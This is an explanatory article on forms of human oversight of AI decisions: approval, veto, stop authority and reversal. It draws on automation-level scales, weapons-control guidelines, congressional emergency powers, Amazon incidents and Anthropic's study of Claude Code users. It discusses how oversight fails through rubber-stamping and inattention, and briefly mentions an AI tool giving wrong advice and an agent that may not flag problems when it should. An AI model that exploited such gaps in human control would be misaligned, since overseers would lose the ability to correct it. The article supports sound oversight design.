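# Human approval of AI decisions compared with a human power to veto, stop or reverse them

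## Approval, veto, stop and reversal

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means people keeping control over what an AI system decides. It takes two broad forms. Either a person approves each decision before it takes effect, or decisions take effect on their own and a person keeps the power to veto them, stop the system, or reverse what it has done. Public agencies face this choice when they use software for tasks such as deciding benefit claims. So do airlines, armed forces, trading firms, and businesses that use AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to do things such as run code, send messages or change records.

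Human approval differs from a power to veto, stop or reverse in what happens to a decision if the human does nothing (the default), when the human can act, and whether the power applies to one decision or the whole system. The two can look alike on a screen, since both may appear as a list of decisions with a button beside each. The overseer is the person or body that holds the power.

| Power | If the overseer does nothing | When the overseer can act | What the power reaches |
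|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The decision does not take effect | Before it takes effect | One decision |
| Veto | The decision takes effect | Before it takes effect, within the veto window | One decision |
| Stop authority | The system goes on deciding | At any time while the system runs | The system and all its further decisions |
| Reversal | The decision stands | After it has taken effect | A past decision, or a batch of them |

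The veto window runs from when the overseer learns of a decision until the overseer can no longer block it. A decision that sits unread in a queue for a day and then takes effect has no veto window.

### The same wrong refusal under each power

At a hypothetical benefits agency, an AI system decides 40,000 claims a day. One claim comes from a woman who has just lost her job. The system matches her to the wage record of another woman with the same name and date of birth, and refuses her claim because the wages on that record are too high. Anyone who opened the record and compared the two women's addresses would see the mistake.

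Under approval, the system's refusal is only a proposal until an officer accepts it. If the officer checks the wage record first, the refusal never reaches the claimant. If no officer gets to the file, no refusal goes out, but the claimant still isn't paid. Inaction under approval leaves things as they were, so if she had already been receiving the benefit and the system had proposed ending it, her payments would have continued.

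Suppose the agency gives its officers a veto instead. It holds every decision for 24 hours and lists it for them to review. If an officer spots the wrong record in that time and blocks the refusal, the claimant is no worse off than under approval. If the officer is ill or busy with other files, the refusal letter goes out the next morning.

A manager who can stop the system may never see the woman's file. The manager sees that refusals for excess income have doubled since a software update, which is enough reason to switch the system off. Stopping it prevents the next day's wrong refusals, including many that no officer would have caught by reviewing cases one at a time. It also delays every correct payment the system would have made, and it does not help the woman if her letter has already gone out.

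Reversal is used when the other powers have failed or did not exist. Suppose a claimant is wrongly refused a benefit. She appeals, an officer finds the error, and the agency replaces the refusal with an award and pays her the money she was owed. But if she lost her flat over unpaid rent in the meantime, the reversal doesn't get it back.

An agency can hold all four powers at once and use different ones for different decisions, such as approval for refusals and a veto for payments. The claimant holds none of them. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on AI agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) distinguish whoever delegates authority to a system from the people who bear the consequences. They argue that those people need their own ways to receive notice, contest decisions and obtain a remedy. An appeal is one such channel. It can lead to a reversal, but the agency or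 a tribunal has to carry it out.

### Sheridan and Verplank's levels of automation

The distinction between approval and veto goes back to work on underwater robots. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people on the surface could control vehicles and mechanical arms on the sea floor when a computer did part of the work. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, people at the time commonly thought of a system as either automated or not. Sheridan and Verplank proposed ten levels between the two extremes.

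*Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy*, by Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, reprints the version of the scale that Sheridan gave in a later book. At level 1 the human does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. At level 5 it "executes that suggestion if the human approves", and at level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". From level 7 up, the computer acts first. At level 7 it then always informs the human, at level 8 only on request, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it ignores the human.

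At both level 5 and level 6, the computer suggests an action to a person who can prevent it. If the person doesn't respond in time because they are absent, late or unsure, the computer does not act at level 5, which requires approval, but does act at level 6, which requires a veto to stop it.

Proud and colleagues, engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center, had to decide how much autonomy each function of a crewed spacecraft should have. They noticed that levels 2 to 4 of Sheridan's scale concern who makes the decision, while levels 5 to 9 concern how it is carried out. Their own scale has eight levels and treats gathering information, analysing it, choosing and acting separately. For acting, level 3 requires human approval. Levels 4 and 5 give the human a veto, with a time limit that is fixed in advance at level 4 and varies with the situation at level 5. At levels 6 and 7 the computer acts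 and the human can override it afterwards, a power of reversal that Sheridan's scale leaves out. The same four-way split is useful in an office, where the benefits system could fetch and compare wage records unsupervised but still need an officer's approval before refusing anybody.

The authority to stop a system appears on neither scale, because both describe how a computer handles one action at a time. It comes from an older engineering tradition of overrides and off switches. But according to guidance from the University of York, some systems are safe only if they keep operating until they reach a "minimum risk state". A self-driving car, for example, must get to the side of the road before it stops. The benefits agency has a milder version of this problem, because someone must decide in advance what happens to queued claims when the system is switched off.

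Shneiderman (2020) criticizes the levels in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, calling the single line from human control to computer autonomy "mind-limiting" because it makes every gain in automation look like a loss of control. He proposes two separate dimensions and wants designers to aim high on both. The objection is sound, but it applies more to how later designers used the scale than to the scale itself. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the original report never meant the levels as guidance for design. His point is still a useful warning for the choice between approval and veto, because the level number gives the default and the timing but not how much the overseer can really control.

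### Consent and exception, in the loop and on the loop

In aviation, these two arrangements are called management by consent and management by exception. Under management by consent, the automation proposes an action and waits for the pilot to agree. Under management by exception, it acts without prior approval and the pilot steps in when something looks wrong. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), a NASA study of how automation should serve flight crews, describes ground proximity warnings that alerted pilots to terrain but left the avoiding manoeuvre to them, so there was no automated action to consent to. It also describes the MD-11 airliner, which rearranged its own subsystems after certain hardware failures without first getting the pilot's consent.

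Writers on autonomous weapons borrowed the levels almost word for word. *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) reduces them to five: (1) a human deliberates before any attack; (2) a human chooses from a list of targets; (3) the program selects a target and a human must approve it; (4) the program selects a target and a human has a limited time to veto it; and (5) the program attacks without human involvement. Approval and veto are again separate levels, and Sharkey ranks approval as the stronger form of control, but his ideal is the first level, which is above both.

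Current writing on AI usually uses the phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". A human in the loop has to act before the system can proceed, which corresponds to management by consent. A human on the loop watches the system work and can intervene, which corresponds to management by exception. Both phrases are looser than the terms they replaced. Some writers use "in the loop" for any arrangement that includes a person. "On the loop" can mean a veto, a stop authority, a power of reversal, or all three, and these would have quite different effects for the woman with the wrong wage record. A policy requiring a human on the loop therefore doesn't specify whether anyone could have kept her letter from going out.

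### Formal power and real control

An officer may have the formal power to block a refusal but no practical chance of doing so. Real control is the ability to change a wrong outcome. For that, the officer needs information, time, competence and authority, and the officer's intervention must affect what happens next.

Information comes first because the rest depends on it. If the wage record is wrong, an officer who sees only "income above limit" has no reason to disagree. In Sharkey's example, a man firing a rifle may look like a hostile target on a screen, when a quick look around might show that he is shooting a wolf that hunts his goats. A coherent picture feels complete, so the person viewing it doesn't look for what is missing. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, the version of Sharkey's text published by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC),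 therefore sets a demanding standard for full control. The commander must be fully aware of the target area at the moment of the attack, be able to react to anything that has changed since the planning, and take an active mental part in the decision. Few offices would meet that standard, and a routine benefit claim may not require it. With AI agents, the information available also depends on how the agent carries out an action. Zhu and Cai point out that a structured request to another program names the operation and its details, so software can check and record it before it runs.

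A lack of time can make human control impossible, even when the rules provide for it. Proud and colleagues note that many of the decisions on which a spacecraft crew's survival depends must be made in a split second. Nobody can approve or veto a decision that quickly. The limit is less obvious in the benefits agency, where the window is officially 24 hours but control depends on how many minutes an officer can spend on each file.

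Older research on automation is pessimistic about operators' competence. Bainbridge (1983) found it ironic that designers saw operators as unreliable and inefficient and wanted to eliminate them, yet built systems that still relied on them to take over in abnormal conditions. *Supervisory Control Systems* (National Research Council, 1983) described a growing class of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Both works concern industrial and technical control rooms. It is reasonable to worry that a claims officer would lose skill in the same way, but neither work tested this.

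Authority means that the overseer can block a decision and the block takes effect. An officer who must justify each block to a manager, but never has to justify letting a decision through, has an incentive to let decisions through. FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, an opinion piece about US federal agencies, warns that an agency can meet a human-in-the-loop rule on paper with a reviewer who has too little information, knowledge, time or institutional backing to challenge the system. It adds that someone must also have the power to suspend the system's deployment. The piece offers no cases, so it shows how such a requirement can fail but not how often it does.

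The last condition is that the intervention must change the outcome. If the officer blocks the refusal but the system repeats the faulty match overnight and refuses again, the outcome is the same. Zhu and Cai call it an error to treat "an available takeover button as proof of effective control", and the same applies to a veto button that isn't connected to the payment system.

People can also lose real control while the formal rules stay the same. Billings reports that designers installed certain cockpit alerts as a backup to pilots' own checks, but that the alerts became the main safeguard after years of dependable service. In two accidents, at Detroit and Dallas, the crews apparently did not check the aircraft's configuration before take-off, although the procedures still required it, and the automated warning that should have caught the omission also failed.

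Oversight records seldom reveal this kind of loss. When an officer approves a decision without examining it, which is called rubber-stamping, the log shows the same approval as it would after a careful reading. A veto power leaves even less evidence, because the officer takes no action whether they studied a decision and found it sound or never opened it. An agency can check for this with a seeded test, in which it deliberately adds bad decisions to the queue and counts how many the overseer blocks. The share of harmful decisions that the overseer blocks is the catch rate.

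People who favour approval and people who favour a veto mostly agree that oversight should be real, but they disagree about which conditions hold up in practice, and for which decisions. Approval depends on whether an officer still exercises judgment late in a long day of files. A veto depends on whether its holder can find one wrong refusal among thousands before the deadline, and whether the veto will still work when needed if nobody has used it for years. The value of stopping the system or reversing a decision depends on how much of the harm has already happened. If the answers differ from one kind of decision to another, it also matters whether an agency can tell in advance which kind it is dealing with.

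## The case for approval before each decision

People who favour approval judge a form of oversight by what happens when the overseer fails. Officers may be ill, behind on their work, or know too little to assess a file. If a decision needs their approval, it is then delayed, whereas a bad decision takes effect if they only have the power to veto it. An officer who is unsure can also withhold approval without having to prove that the system is wrong.

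### The argument from defaults

Suppose the benefits agency's system also checks people who already receive money, and proposes ending 1,000 payments a day. Officers review 800 of them. One proposal in 20 is wrong, so about 10 of the 200 that nobody reads are wrong. If the officers hold a veto, about 10 people a day lose their income by mistake. If the officers must approve each proposal, those 10 keep their income, but the agency also keeps paying about 190 people who no longer qualify until someone reaches their files.

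The 800 proposals that officers do read come out the same under either rule, provided they read with the same care. The default matters only for the other 200. Let p be the share of proposals that are wrong, H the harm that one wrong decision does, and D the cost of delaying one correct decision. Approval then does less damage than a veto when

p × H > (1 − p) × D

If one cut-off in 20 is a mistake, approving each one beforehand is justified only if the mistaken cut-off does more harm than delaying the other 19. It plausibly does, since a person without income can lose their home, while the agency loses some money through the delays and may recover part of it. If only one in 1,000 is a mistake, that mistake has to do more harm than 999 delays, and approval becomes hard to defend unless a wrong decision does grave harm.

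This is why supporters of approval emphasize irreversible harm. If the agency can correct a mistake within days at little cost, H is small. If somebody loses a home or dies because of the mistake, a later correction repairs little, so the decision has to be right before it takes effect. A veto holder can also block a harmful decision beforehand, but only if they notice it before the veto period ends.

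Approval also requires the system to justify a decision before it takes effect, whereas under a veto a person needs a reason to stop it. In the case of the woman with the wrong wage record, the agency could require every proposed refusal to show both addresses, and an officer could send back any file without them. The agency could demand the same explanations under a veto, but a badly explained refusal would still go out unless somebody objected.

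Finally, requiring approval means that a named person has judged each decision that takes effect. A claimant who appeals can ask what the approving officer looked at. In computer security, *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents* (Sarginson, 2026) argues for human authorisation that others can verify.

The record can also be unfair to the person who signs. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times, cites the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone". A person inside an automated system may absorb the blame when the whole system fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. An officer with thirty seconds per file would be in that position. A signature is good evidence of responsibility only if the officer had a fair chance to refuse to sign.

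### Sharkey's objection to a short veto

The argument is strongest for weapons, because nobody can reverse a death. On Noel Sharkey's five-level scale, a human must approve each target at level 3 and has a limited time to veto the attack at level 4. In his guidelines for ICRAC, Sharkey calls level 4 unacceptable on legal and psychological grounds.

The legal reason comes from presumptions in international humanitarian law that protect civilians, such as the rule that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. At level 4 the attack goes ahead unless someone intervenes, so an operator's doubt protects that person only if the operator acts on it.

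The psychological reason for requiring approval is that a short deadline for a veto leaves the operator with only fast, automatic reasoning. Sharkey contrasts this with slower deliberation, which needs attention and memory and is easily disrupted by stress or hurry. Automatic reasoning resolves ambiguous evidence at once and infers intentions to fit, so an operator may mistake people loading muckrakes onto a truck for people loading rifles. As an example of such errors, Sharkey cites the Iraq war, in which the US Army's Patriot missiles hit two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, and three crew members died. He attributes the errors to the demand for a fast veto.

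A longer time to respond would answer much of the psychological objection but none of the legal one. With 24 hours, a claims officer could deliberate, but the refusal would still go out if the officer did nothing. How far the legal objection applies to office decisions therefore depends on whether the law governing them also favours the person affected when the facts are in doubt.

Sharkey doesn't think approval alone solves the problem. He calls level 3 unacceptable too, because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer and not look for evidence against it. He cites an experiment by M. L. Cummings on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators whose task was to approve them became significantly less accurate. He could accept level 2, at which a person chooses from a list of targets, if the person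 has enough time and few distractions. He still worries that operators given a ranked list may simply take the target at the top.

Sharkey defends deliberation, and he values approval only as far as it leaves room for deliberation. Supporters of approval can accept this and still prefer level 3 to level 4, because nobody is killed at level 3 if the operator does nothing. That advantage disappears if operators approve out of habit, as they may when they have many decisions to make. A later working paper, ICRAC (2019), builds his levels into if-then rules in which the mission, the place and the weapon's tasks determine how much human control the law should require.

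### Congress and the National Emergencies Act

The United States has spent fifty years testing a veto over a single powerful decision-maker, the president. When a president declares a national emergency, various laws give the executive powers it doesn't otherwise have. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), the Senate created a committee in the early 1970s to study ending the only emergency it knew to be in force, which President Truman had declared in 1950. Congress had kept such poor track of these declarations that the committee found four emergencies in force.

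The National Emergencies Act of 1976 let presidents continue to declare emergencies without asking Congress first, but gave Congress a way to end them. According to a fact sheet from POGO, a government watchdog group, the original law allowed Congress to end an emergency at any time by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each chamber and no presidential signature. An emergency would also expire after a year unless the president renewed it. This puts no outside check on the president, although it resembles an approval rule.

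Congress lost its simple-majority power because of an immigration case, *INS v. Chadha*. The law at issue let either chamber veto a decision to allow a particular person to stay in the country, and the House had used this power against Jagdish Chadha. The Supreme Court ruled for him in 1983. According to an opinion article in The Hill, the Court held that Congress makes law when it reverses an action that existing law authorised, and must therefore send its measure to the president to sign or veto. Congress amended the Emergencies Act in 1985 to comply, replacing "concurrent resolution" with "joint resolution" throughout, according to notes to the US Code on govinfo.

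A joint resolution goes to the president, who can veto it. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, so ending an emergency against the president's wishes now requires that margin instead of the simple majority it once took. In testimony, the Niskanen Center, a think tank, described this as "effectively neutering" Congress's ability to push back.

Later votes show how large the gap is. *Trust the Process* (Manne and Weinberger, 2020) gives the figures for the emergency that President Trump declared at the southern border in 2019. The figures for his emergency over Canada, on which he based tariffs, come from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR, 2026), *Senate votes to block tariffs on Canada* from Senator Kaine's office, and Fortune (2026). The last column gives two-thirds of the votes cast.

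| Vote to end an emergency | For | Against | Votes needed to override a veto at the same turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, February 2019 (border) | 245 | 182 | 285 |
| Senate, March 2019 (border) | 59 | 41 | 67 |
| Senate, April 2025 (Canada) | 51 | 48 | 66 |
| Senate, later in 2025 (Canada) | 50 | 46 | 64 |
| House, February 2026 (Canada) | 219 | 211 | 287 |

A majority voted to end the emergency every time, but no vote came close to the number needed to override a veto. In 2019 Trump vetoed the resolution the day after the Senate passed it, and the emergency was still in force more than a year later. Meanwhile his administration diverted $3.6 billion from 127 military construction projects to begin building a border wall.

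Besides the president's veto, another difficulty is that Congress has to hold a vote. The Act requires each chamber to "meet to consider a vote" on each emergency every six months. The Congressional Research Service found that one Senate committee did such reviews in 1979 and 1980, but it found no public record after that of Congress discussing whether to end an emergency until the Congress of 2005–2006. By February 2025, members had submitted 16 resolutions to end emergencies, and one had become law.

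Party leaders can also try to keep a vote from happening, since under a veto anyone who wants a decision to stand only has to keep the overseer from acting. Roll Call's *House rejects rule that would block floor votes to end tariffs* (2026) reports that in February 2026 House leaders proposed a procedural rule that would have barred votes on the tariff emergencies until July 31. The Act sets its deadline for a vote in days, and Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, objected that the rule "literally says a day is not a day". The House rejected the rule by 217 votes to 214.

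Reformers therefore want to reverse the default. Aftergood (2019), in *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of “National Emergencies”*, describes the ARTICLE ONE Act, a bill that would end an emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it. EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026) reports that the law professor Ilya Somin, writing with Joshua Braver, has proposed short expiry periods, congressional approval and closer review by the courts.

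Under the bill, a president would need a majority in both chambers to keep an emergency going, and either chamber could end it by doing nothing. Given the 2019 votes, the border emergency would have lapsed. The rule is compatible with *Chadha* because the approval would be a law that passes both chambers and goes to the president.

The text that Representative Roy put forward in June 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), shows what approval needs in order to work:

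- The president would have to report to Congress on the circumstances, the expected duration, the planned actions and the legal powers behind them.
- Congress could approve some of those powers and strike out others.
- A committee that sat on the approval resolution for 10 days would lose control of it, so a few members could not end an emergency by stalling.
- If an attack or other emergency physically kept Congress from meeting, the 30 days would start only when it first convened.
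- After a failed approval, the president could not declare an emergency over the same circumstances for the rest of the term. Without that ban, a president could repeat the declaration every month, much as the benefits system could repeat its faulty match overnight.

The bill would let the president act for 30 days before needing approval, so it is not a pure case of approval. When an emergency ended, only money the government had not yet committed would go back to its original purpose. The bill also exempts emergencies based on a separate list of laws. To enact it, Congress would need either the president's signature or the same two-thirds majority it has failed to reach under the present rule.

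Few overseers of AI systems face an opponent who can veto their veto, so *Chadha* has no close parallel in a benefits office. But the more general problem also arises for an officer who must justify every block to a manager.

### Amazon's review of code changes

Organisations sometimes add an approval step after an accident. In December 2025 a fault interrupted AWS Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon's cloud business use to track their spending. The Financial Times attributed the fault to AI, while Amazon blamed an employee's error in setting access controls. Amazon said its new safeguards included "mandatory peer review for production access" (access to live systems).

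In March 2026, the press reported a stricter rule at Amazon, which the company disputes. Its retail site had suffered four serious incidents in a week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times described an email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, about requiring senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon told Fortune that it has no such requirement, and in a statement it called reports of new approval requirements false.

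*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites CNBC's account of the internal documents, in which Treadwell wrote that the company had not fully established safeguards for generative AI and would introduce "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. The evidence as a whole suggests that Amazon's managers wanted more scrutiny of AI-assisted work, but it doesn't establish that the reported sign-off rule ever applied.

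According to Amazon, only one of the outages involved an AI tool. An engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, so a human had already decided to make the change. The case for senior sign-off is that a second, more experienced person might have known the wiki was out of date. None of these accounts shows whether extra review reduced the number of outages.

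### When silence harms the people who are waiting

Inaction isn't safe for someone waiting for approval, though the argument from defaults assumes it is. The woman who has lost her job receives nothing while her claim is in the queue. If an agency has too few officers, people can go without money for months even though no one has refused their claims.

The EU Services Directive of 2006 reverses the default for many businesses in this position. When a service provider needs a permit from a public authority, the authority must set a time limit for its answer in advance, and may extend it once if the case is complex. If the authority hasn't answered when the time runs out, the permit generally counts as granted, which lawyers call tacit authorisation. This spares the applicant an indefinite wait and turns the authority's power of approval into a power to veto the permit before the deadline.

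Supporters of approval can reply that the Directive also limits the rule. Member states may make other arrangements when an overriding public interest, including the legitimate interests of third parties, justifies them. A state may therefore require an actual decision when wrongly granting an application could injure someone other than the applicant.

The reply also depends on what the person is waiting for. If it is a permit or a benefit payment, delay can harm the applicant, for example by leaving a claimant unable to pay the rent. In the inequality above, D is then large, while H may be no more than an overpayment that the agency can try to recover. The same reasoning that supports requiring approval before the agency ends a payment can therefore support letting a payment go through when no officer has answered. The case for prior approval is strongest for decisions that take something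 away or could hurt a third party.

For the remaining decisions, they can try to shorten the wait for an approver's answer and reduce the harm it does. An agency could pass an overdue file to another officer, or pay the claimant provisionally until somebody decides. Both measures cost money, and provisional payments will sometimes go to people who don't qualify.

Tacit authorisation also carries a risk with automated systems that it doesn't carry with ordinary permit applications. Businesses apply separately, so a mistake in one application is little reason to expect the same mistake in the next. A faulty software update can produce thousands of proposals in a day with the same error. If they arrive faster than officers can read them, a rule that treats silence as consent will approve the unread ones all at once when the deadline passes.

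## The case for a veto and a power to stop

Supporters of a veto first argue that an agency's officers have limited time, and under an approval rule they must spend it on every decision, including the great majority that are correct. Supporters would instead let decisions take effect by default and have officers look closely at the doubtful ones. A manager could stop the whole system if the same mistake turned up in many files at once.

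### The argument from scarce attention

Give the benefits agency 50 officers, each working seven and a half hours a day. If they must approve all 40,000 claims, each claim gets about 34 seconds. If they hold a veto and choose which claims to open, they can spend half an hour on each of 750. Assume that a 34-second look catches 10% of wrong decisions and a half-hour check catches 90%, and let s be the share of the day's wrong decisions that fall among the 750. The officers then catch more with the veto when

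0.9 × s > 0.1

The 750 files must therefore include more than 11% of the wrong decisions. Those files are less than 2% of all claims, so the agency has to find wrong decisions at about six times the rate of random selection. It can probably do that if wrong decisions leave a visible sign, such as a wage record whose address differs from the claimant's. Otherwise, a quick look at every claim catches more of them.

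If the officers instead kept the approval rule and spent half an hour on each file, they would leave 39,250 claims undecided on the first day and another 39,250 on the second. Under a veto, a claimant whose papers are in order gets paid the next morning whether or not an officer has opened the file.

Legislatures have the same problem with the agencies they supervise. Lupia and McCubbins (1994) point out in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* that watching officials directly takes time that legislators could spend on other work. It also defeats one of the main reasons for delegating, which is to leave the work to specialists.

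Users of AI agents face approval requests many times an hour. In March 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, by default asked the user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users approve 93% of these requests and stop paying close attention over time. The blogger thezvi likewise wrote in *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7* that many people had been clicking yes mostly without thinking. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so the 93% approval rate doesn't prove inattention. But in that case, even a careful user had to read 93 harmless requests for every seven to refuse.

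Checking a system still takes work when people hold a veto. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, agree that constant approval takes a lot of work and becomes a habit, but argue that less supervision at each step creates work elsewhere. Someone must set the limits of the system's authority beforehand, keep records good enough to show when it goes wrong, and repair the damage afterwards. An agency that switches to a veto and cuts its staff to match may leave nobody with time for these jobs.

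### The threat of a veto

A veto can also change decisions that nobody vetoes. Lupia and McCubbins reason that when officials have to give something up to act, they prefer actions that the legislature won't reverse. If legislators can tell good proposals from bad ones, officials have more reason to make good ones. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, argues that congressional oversight has a significant effect on what agencies do, even though Congress is poorly designed to provide it. Counting vetoes may therefore understate what a veto achieves, although the count would also be low if nobody were watching.

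The threat of a veto influences the people who build and run a benefits system, but not the system itself if it applies fixed rules. If a software team knows that officers will block a thousand bad refusals and that a manager may then switch the system off, the team has a reason to test an update before releasing it.

This kind of pressure can also make decisions worse. *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, which uses the Los Angeles police as its example, argues that outside monitoring can make officials worry too much about being investigated. A benefits team with the same worry might loosen its rules to avoid complaints, and pay people who don't qualify.

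### Police patrols and fire alarms

An overseer who doesn't read every file needs a way to know which ones to read. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished two ways for Congress to oversee government agencies, which they called police patrols and fire alarms.

In a police patrol, Congress looks for problems itself, for example by reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, making field observations and holding hearings (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes). With fire alarms, Congress sets up a system for citizens and interest groups to do the watching. It gives them access to information and standing to challenge decisions in court, helps them act together, and steps in when they raise the alarm. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) describes the argument that alarms take fewer of Congress's resources than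 patrols, so a Congress that seems passive hasn't necessarily given up its control.

Approving every decision involves more checking than a patrol, since police on patrol don't search every house. A veto can work with patrols, alarms or both.

Affected people often know things that an overseer doesn't. The woman with the wrong wage record knows at once that she never earned those wages, while an officer would not suspect a mistake unless they opened the record. Her complaint can also help people who don't complain. Once an officer has confirmed the mistake, the agency can search for every refusal based only on a matching name and date of birth, and a manager can stop the system until engineers have fixed the matching.

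For complaints to support a veto and not just a later reversal, however, the agency must tell claimants about a proposed refusal during the 24-hour hold, show them the record behind it and give them a quick way to object. A posted letter would probably arrive too late.

The overseer must also be able to believe the alarm. Lupia and McCubbins model this as a game in which an informed person tells a legislator whether a proposal is better or worse than the existing policy. With probability v, somebody else then reveals the truth, and an informant caught lying faces a penalty t. The expected penalty for a lie is t × v, and the informant has a reason to lie only if the expected gain is larger. If the penalty for a false complaint is $500 and the agency checks one complaint in five, the expected penalty is $100.

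The legislator also learns more from an alarm if the informant wants the same outcome as the legislator, or if an informed person has visibly gone to some trouble, as an official does in making a proposal. If neither is true, and there is no penalty and no chance of a check, the legislator learns nothing. A claimant wants the money whether or not she qualifies, so her interests differ from the agency's. But her complaint is still useful, because an officer can check her address in minutes.

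Overseers may also like alarms for a worse reason. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) cites the political scientist Morris Fiorina, who observed that members of Congress gain little at elections from the time and effort they put into oversight. But responding to a fire alarm brings headlines. A benefits manager could have similar incentives, since they have to respond to a scandal but get no credit for a quiet month of checking files. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) note, however, that congressional committees also spend considerable resources monitoring agencies.

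### Claimants who never complain

Complaints give a lopsided picture of an agency's mistakes. Cameron and Gordon compare the people an agency serves to students, who complain about a surprisingly low grade but not a surprisingly high one. A claimant who wrongly gets money has no reason to report it, so an agency that relied on complaints would hear a lot about wrong refusals and almost nothing about overpayments. This matters because, according to Prendergast's *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (2003), investigations are the main check on officials such as those who decide benefits, and they usually start with a sign that something has gone wrong.

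Many people with good reason to complain may not do so either. They may be ill, struggle to read the letter, or assume the computer is right. The woman with the wrong wage record has an easy case because she can see that the wages aren't hers. If the system had refused her because of a risk score, she would have nothing to compare the score with.

It is often unclear whether people affected by an AI agent's actions have any way to complain. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about AI agent systems, including 46 research papers. Of these documents, 37 clearly showed how the system records or monitors what an agent does, but only two clearly showed how to recover from a wrong action and only one how to challenge it. Shi and DiFranzo chose technically detailed documents and looked only at what these made public, so some systems may have complaint channels that the documents leave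 out.

Too many alarms also cause trouble. Cameron and Gordon describe research on appeal courts, where a dissenting judge can alert the Supreme Court that colleagues have departed from its doctrine. If the dissenter holds extreme views and dissents too often, the Supreme Court may start to ignore the dissents. A benefits agency could likewise start to ignore a firm that appeals against every refusal, including the correct ones.

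The agency can compensate by having officers check a random sample of decisions each week that nobody has complained about, including payments. If one decision in 100 is wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). At half an hour per file, checking the sample would take four of the 50 officers a full working week. That is manageable, and it gives some protection to claimants who don't complain, though only from mistakes that an officer can recognise in the file.

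### Anthropic's study of users who stop approving

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines what people do when they can choose between approving each step and intervening. Its researchers used software designed to protect users' privacy to analyse millions of interactions from Claude Code and from the service through which businesses build their own agents on Anthropic's models. They could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but could see only single actions in the business service.

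Claude Code lets users approve actions one by one or switch on automatic approval. Among users who had signed up after 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops, and half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds. An interruption is a small-scale use of the power to stop, because it halts the agent while it is working. The user can then redirect it.

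Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent but do it differently, by watching it work and stepping in when something needs correcting. The data from business customers are consistent with this. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, where approving every step is less practical. Both figures are upper limits, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement when there was none.

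The study also found that Claude Code can direct users' attention by stopping to ask for clarification, without relying on them to notice a problem first. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In the benefits office, a system that flagged its doubtful cases would help officers choose their 750 files. But Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments, and a benefits system that treated a shared name and birth date as proof of identity would not flag those matches as doubtful.

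### What the interruptions can and cannot show

The rise in interruptions may have a simpler explanation than greater vigilance, as Anthropic itself points out. Users on automatic approval can object to a step only by interrupting, whereas users who approve each step can refuse a bad one when the request appears, and so rarely need to interrupt.

By a rough calculation, the increase in automatic approval from 20% to 40% of sessions would explain the whole rise in interruptions, from 5% to 9% of turns, if users interrupted 1% of turns under manual approval and 21% under automatic approval. This assumes that experience doesn't change how users behave under either setting, and that sessions under both have the same number of turns. A gap of 20 percentage points between the settings is possible but large, so the settings may account for only part of the rise. The study doesn't give separate rates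 for the two kinds of session.

Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more human input, as Anthropic acknowledges. These users are also unusual, since anyone who signed up after 19 September and reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared had averaged about five sessions a day. The comparison may therefore partly reflect who keeps using the product that much, rather than how a typical user changes with practice. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder's news report on the study, calls the increase slight.

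The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. That category combines users who had forgotten to mention something with users who had caught a mistake, and only the second group was exercising oversight. Another 17% interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Smaller groups already had the help they needed, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. Preventing harm is not among the common reasons listed, although the list is incomplete and some corrections may have prevented harm.

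Claude, the model users had interrupted, also classified their reasons for interrupting. It relied on the record of each session, but users don't always explain why they press stop. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the conversations to check Claude's classifications.

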